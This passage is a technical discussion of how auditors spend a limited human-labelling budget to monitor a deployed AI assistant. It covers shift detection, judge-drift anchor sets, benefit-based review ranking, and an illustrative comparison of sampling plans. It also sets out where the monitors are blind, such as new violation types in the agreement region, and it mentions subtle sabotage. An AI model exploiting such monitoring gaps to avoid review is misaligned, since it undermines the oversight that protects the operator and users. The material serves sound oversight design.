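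Automatic labels can speed up these tests a little. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined one true label at each step with 15 labels from a model, using the true labels to correct the model's bias. They monitored a small language model answering questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined test raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. When GPT-4.1 supplied the automatic labels, the alarm came at about step 450.

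Testing each topic separately can help more when a problem is confined to one topic. In Li's experiments, separate tests detected a mild decline in quality in one topic, while a test on all topics together never did, even when an expensive language-model judge scored 30% of the items. In the betting example, suppose the extra violations all occur in one of ten equally large groups of transcripts. To keep the overall false-alarm limit at 5% with ten tests, each alarm threshold must rise from 20 to 200. But the share of violations in the affected group rises from 0.03% to 0.53%, so the alarm comes after about 26 days instead of 53.

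An alarm may also mean that the judge's standard has changed. Li distinguishes this from a change in the product with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. The method identified a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs, and a switch to a stricter prompt in 110 of 120.

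An auditor could test human reviewers similarly by mixing a few old transcripts with settled labels into their work. Twenty a day would take 2% of the budget. But a fixed set cannot measure how well anyone judges types of violation that emerged after the auditor assembled it.

### Alarms without labels

Tests on unlabelled transcripts can detect covariate shift without using human labels. They cannot detect pure concept drift, because it leaves P(*x*) unchanged. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), such methods rely on the two often happening together.

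Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024) try to detect only harmful changes. They train a second model to predict where the first makes large errors, and raise an alarm when the share of predicted large errors rises. To create a shift in their tests, they left certain groups out of the training data and gradually reintroduced them. The second model predicted errors poorly overall, but usually at least three quarters of the cases it flagged did have large errors.

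The limit on false alarms holds only if wrongly singled-out cases do not become more common in deployment, which an auditor cannot check without labels. The limit also does not cover missed changes. If the second model treats calendar invitations as easy cases, it will raise no alarm about them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' image tests, a different label-free method never raised an alarm, while both methods that used labels did.

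### Ranking by risk or by the benefit of review

The part of the budget meant for finding individual violations usually goes to the transcripts with the highest scores. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should instead start where a review would do the most good. They rank each answer from an AI assistant by

*r* × *c* × *h* / *q*,

where *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how easily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is how much harm the error would do and *q* is the cost of the review. A suspicious answer with *r* = 0.9, *c* = 0.09 and *h* = 2 scores 0.16 at a cost of 1. A less suspicious one with *r* = 0.5 scores 0.5 if its error is easy to correct (*c* = 1) and does half as much harm (*h* = 1), so it comes first.

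The benchmark contains 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, and half of the answers are wrong. The table shows the results of reviewing 144 answers, or 20%.

| | Ranked by risk | Ranked by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers nobody reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers remaining after correction | 88.1% | 71.6% |

With 144 reviews, both rankings found almost as many wrong answers as possible, though even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by benefit led to about 102 corrections, compared with 43 for the other ranking. But it also left more serious errors unreviewed. For example, it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because such errors are hard to correct.

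The results depend on simplifying assumptions. Park and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, assigned *c* and *h* by type of error and gave every review the same cost. They used no human reviewers and counted a correction only if a fixed rule could produce it from the source data. When they randomly changed the two ratings behind *c* by up to 0.3, ranking by benefit still led to more corrections in 84% of trials.

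In a safety audit, ease of correction may be a poor measure of benefit. Subtle sabotage could be hard to confirm and impossible to undo, yet finding one case might justify withdrawing the model. An auditor could instead define *c* as the chance that a verdict would change what the operator does. Ranking by benefit still depends on estimated risk, so a new violation with a very low risk score would stay near the bottom of the list.

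### Three plans for 1,000 labels a day

This comparison uses invented numbers for illustration. The classifiers disagree about the 2,000 transcripts in the middle band, but agree that the top band contains violations and the low band is harmless. Each plan has a budget of 1,000 labels. The all-disagreement plan uses them all on the middle band, the all-random plan samples from all traffic, and the mixture assigns 800 to the middle band and reserves 200 for a random sample of all traffic.

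Each plan faces three situations:

- Traffic is stable, with 2,000 violations a day.
- New users change the mix. The kinds of violation that the classifiers miss in the low band become ten times as common, rising from 300 to 3,000 a day, which brings the total to 4,700.
- A new type of violation appears in the agreement region, in the form of 500 calendar invitations a day, which brings the total to 2,500.

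| Situation | Result | All disagreement | All random | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Labels on disputed transcripts a day | 1,000 | 2 | 800 |
| Stable | Violations found a day | 400 | 2 | 320 |
| Stable | Standard error of the estimate | No estimate | 200 | 260 |
| Changed mix | Violations found a day | 400 | 5 | 321 |
| Changed mix | Average time to an alarm | Never | Under 1 day | 4 days |
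| Changed mix | Standard error of the estimate | No estimate | 360 | 720 |
| New type | Invitations found a day | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New type | Average time to the first one | Never | 2 days | 10 days |
| New type | Standard error of the estimate | No estimate | 240 | 390 |

The estimates, made after a month in each situation, give the average number of violations a day. They use labels on randomly chosen transcripts to correct the monitor's count, and the mixture uses its 800 labels in the middle band to estimate that band separately. The alarm is a betting test for a tenfold rise in missed violations.

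The all-disagreement plan finds 400 violations a day in every situation, so the auditor cannot tell from its results that anything has changed. It would do best if the new users instead brought more transcripts that the classifiers dispute. The auditor would detect both changes soonest with the all-random plan, but that plan would need 400 days to collect as many labels on disputed transcripts as the mixture collects in one. The mixture collects a fifth fewer of these labels than the all-disagreement plan, but it lets the auditor detect both changes and estimate the violation rate.

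The best size for the floor depends on how much harm a delay would do. With *n* random labels a day, the average wait for the first calendar invitation is 2,000/*n* days. A floor of 50 gives a wait of 40 days, 200 gives 10, 400 gives 5 and 800 gives 2.5. Raising the floor from 200 to 400 shortens the wait by 5 days and leaves 200 fewer labels a day for disputed transcripts. Raising it from 400 to 800 shortens the wait by only 2.5 days and leaves 400 fewer.

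Once a reviewer has found one invitation, the auditor can search the log for similar ones instead of relying on chance to find them. The auditor can then label a few hundred and add a feature that helps to separate theft from ordinary scheduling. After the auditor restarts with this feature, the classifiers can disagree about invitations, so the disagreement-based part of the budget can help to train the monitor on them.
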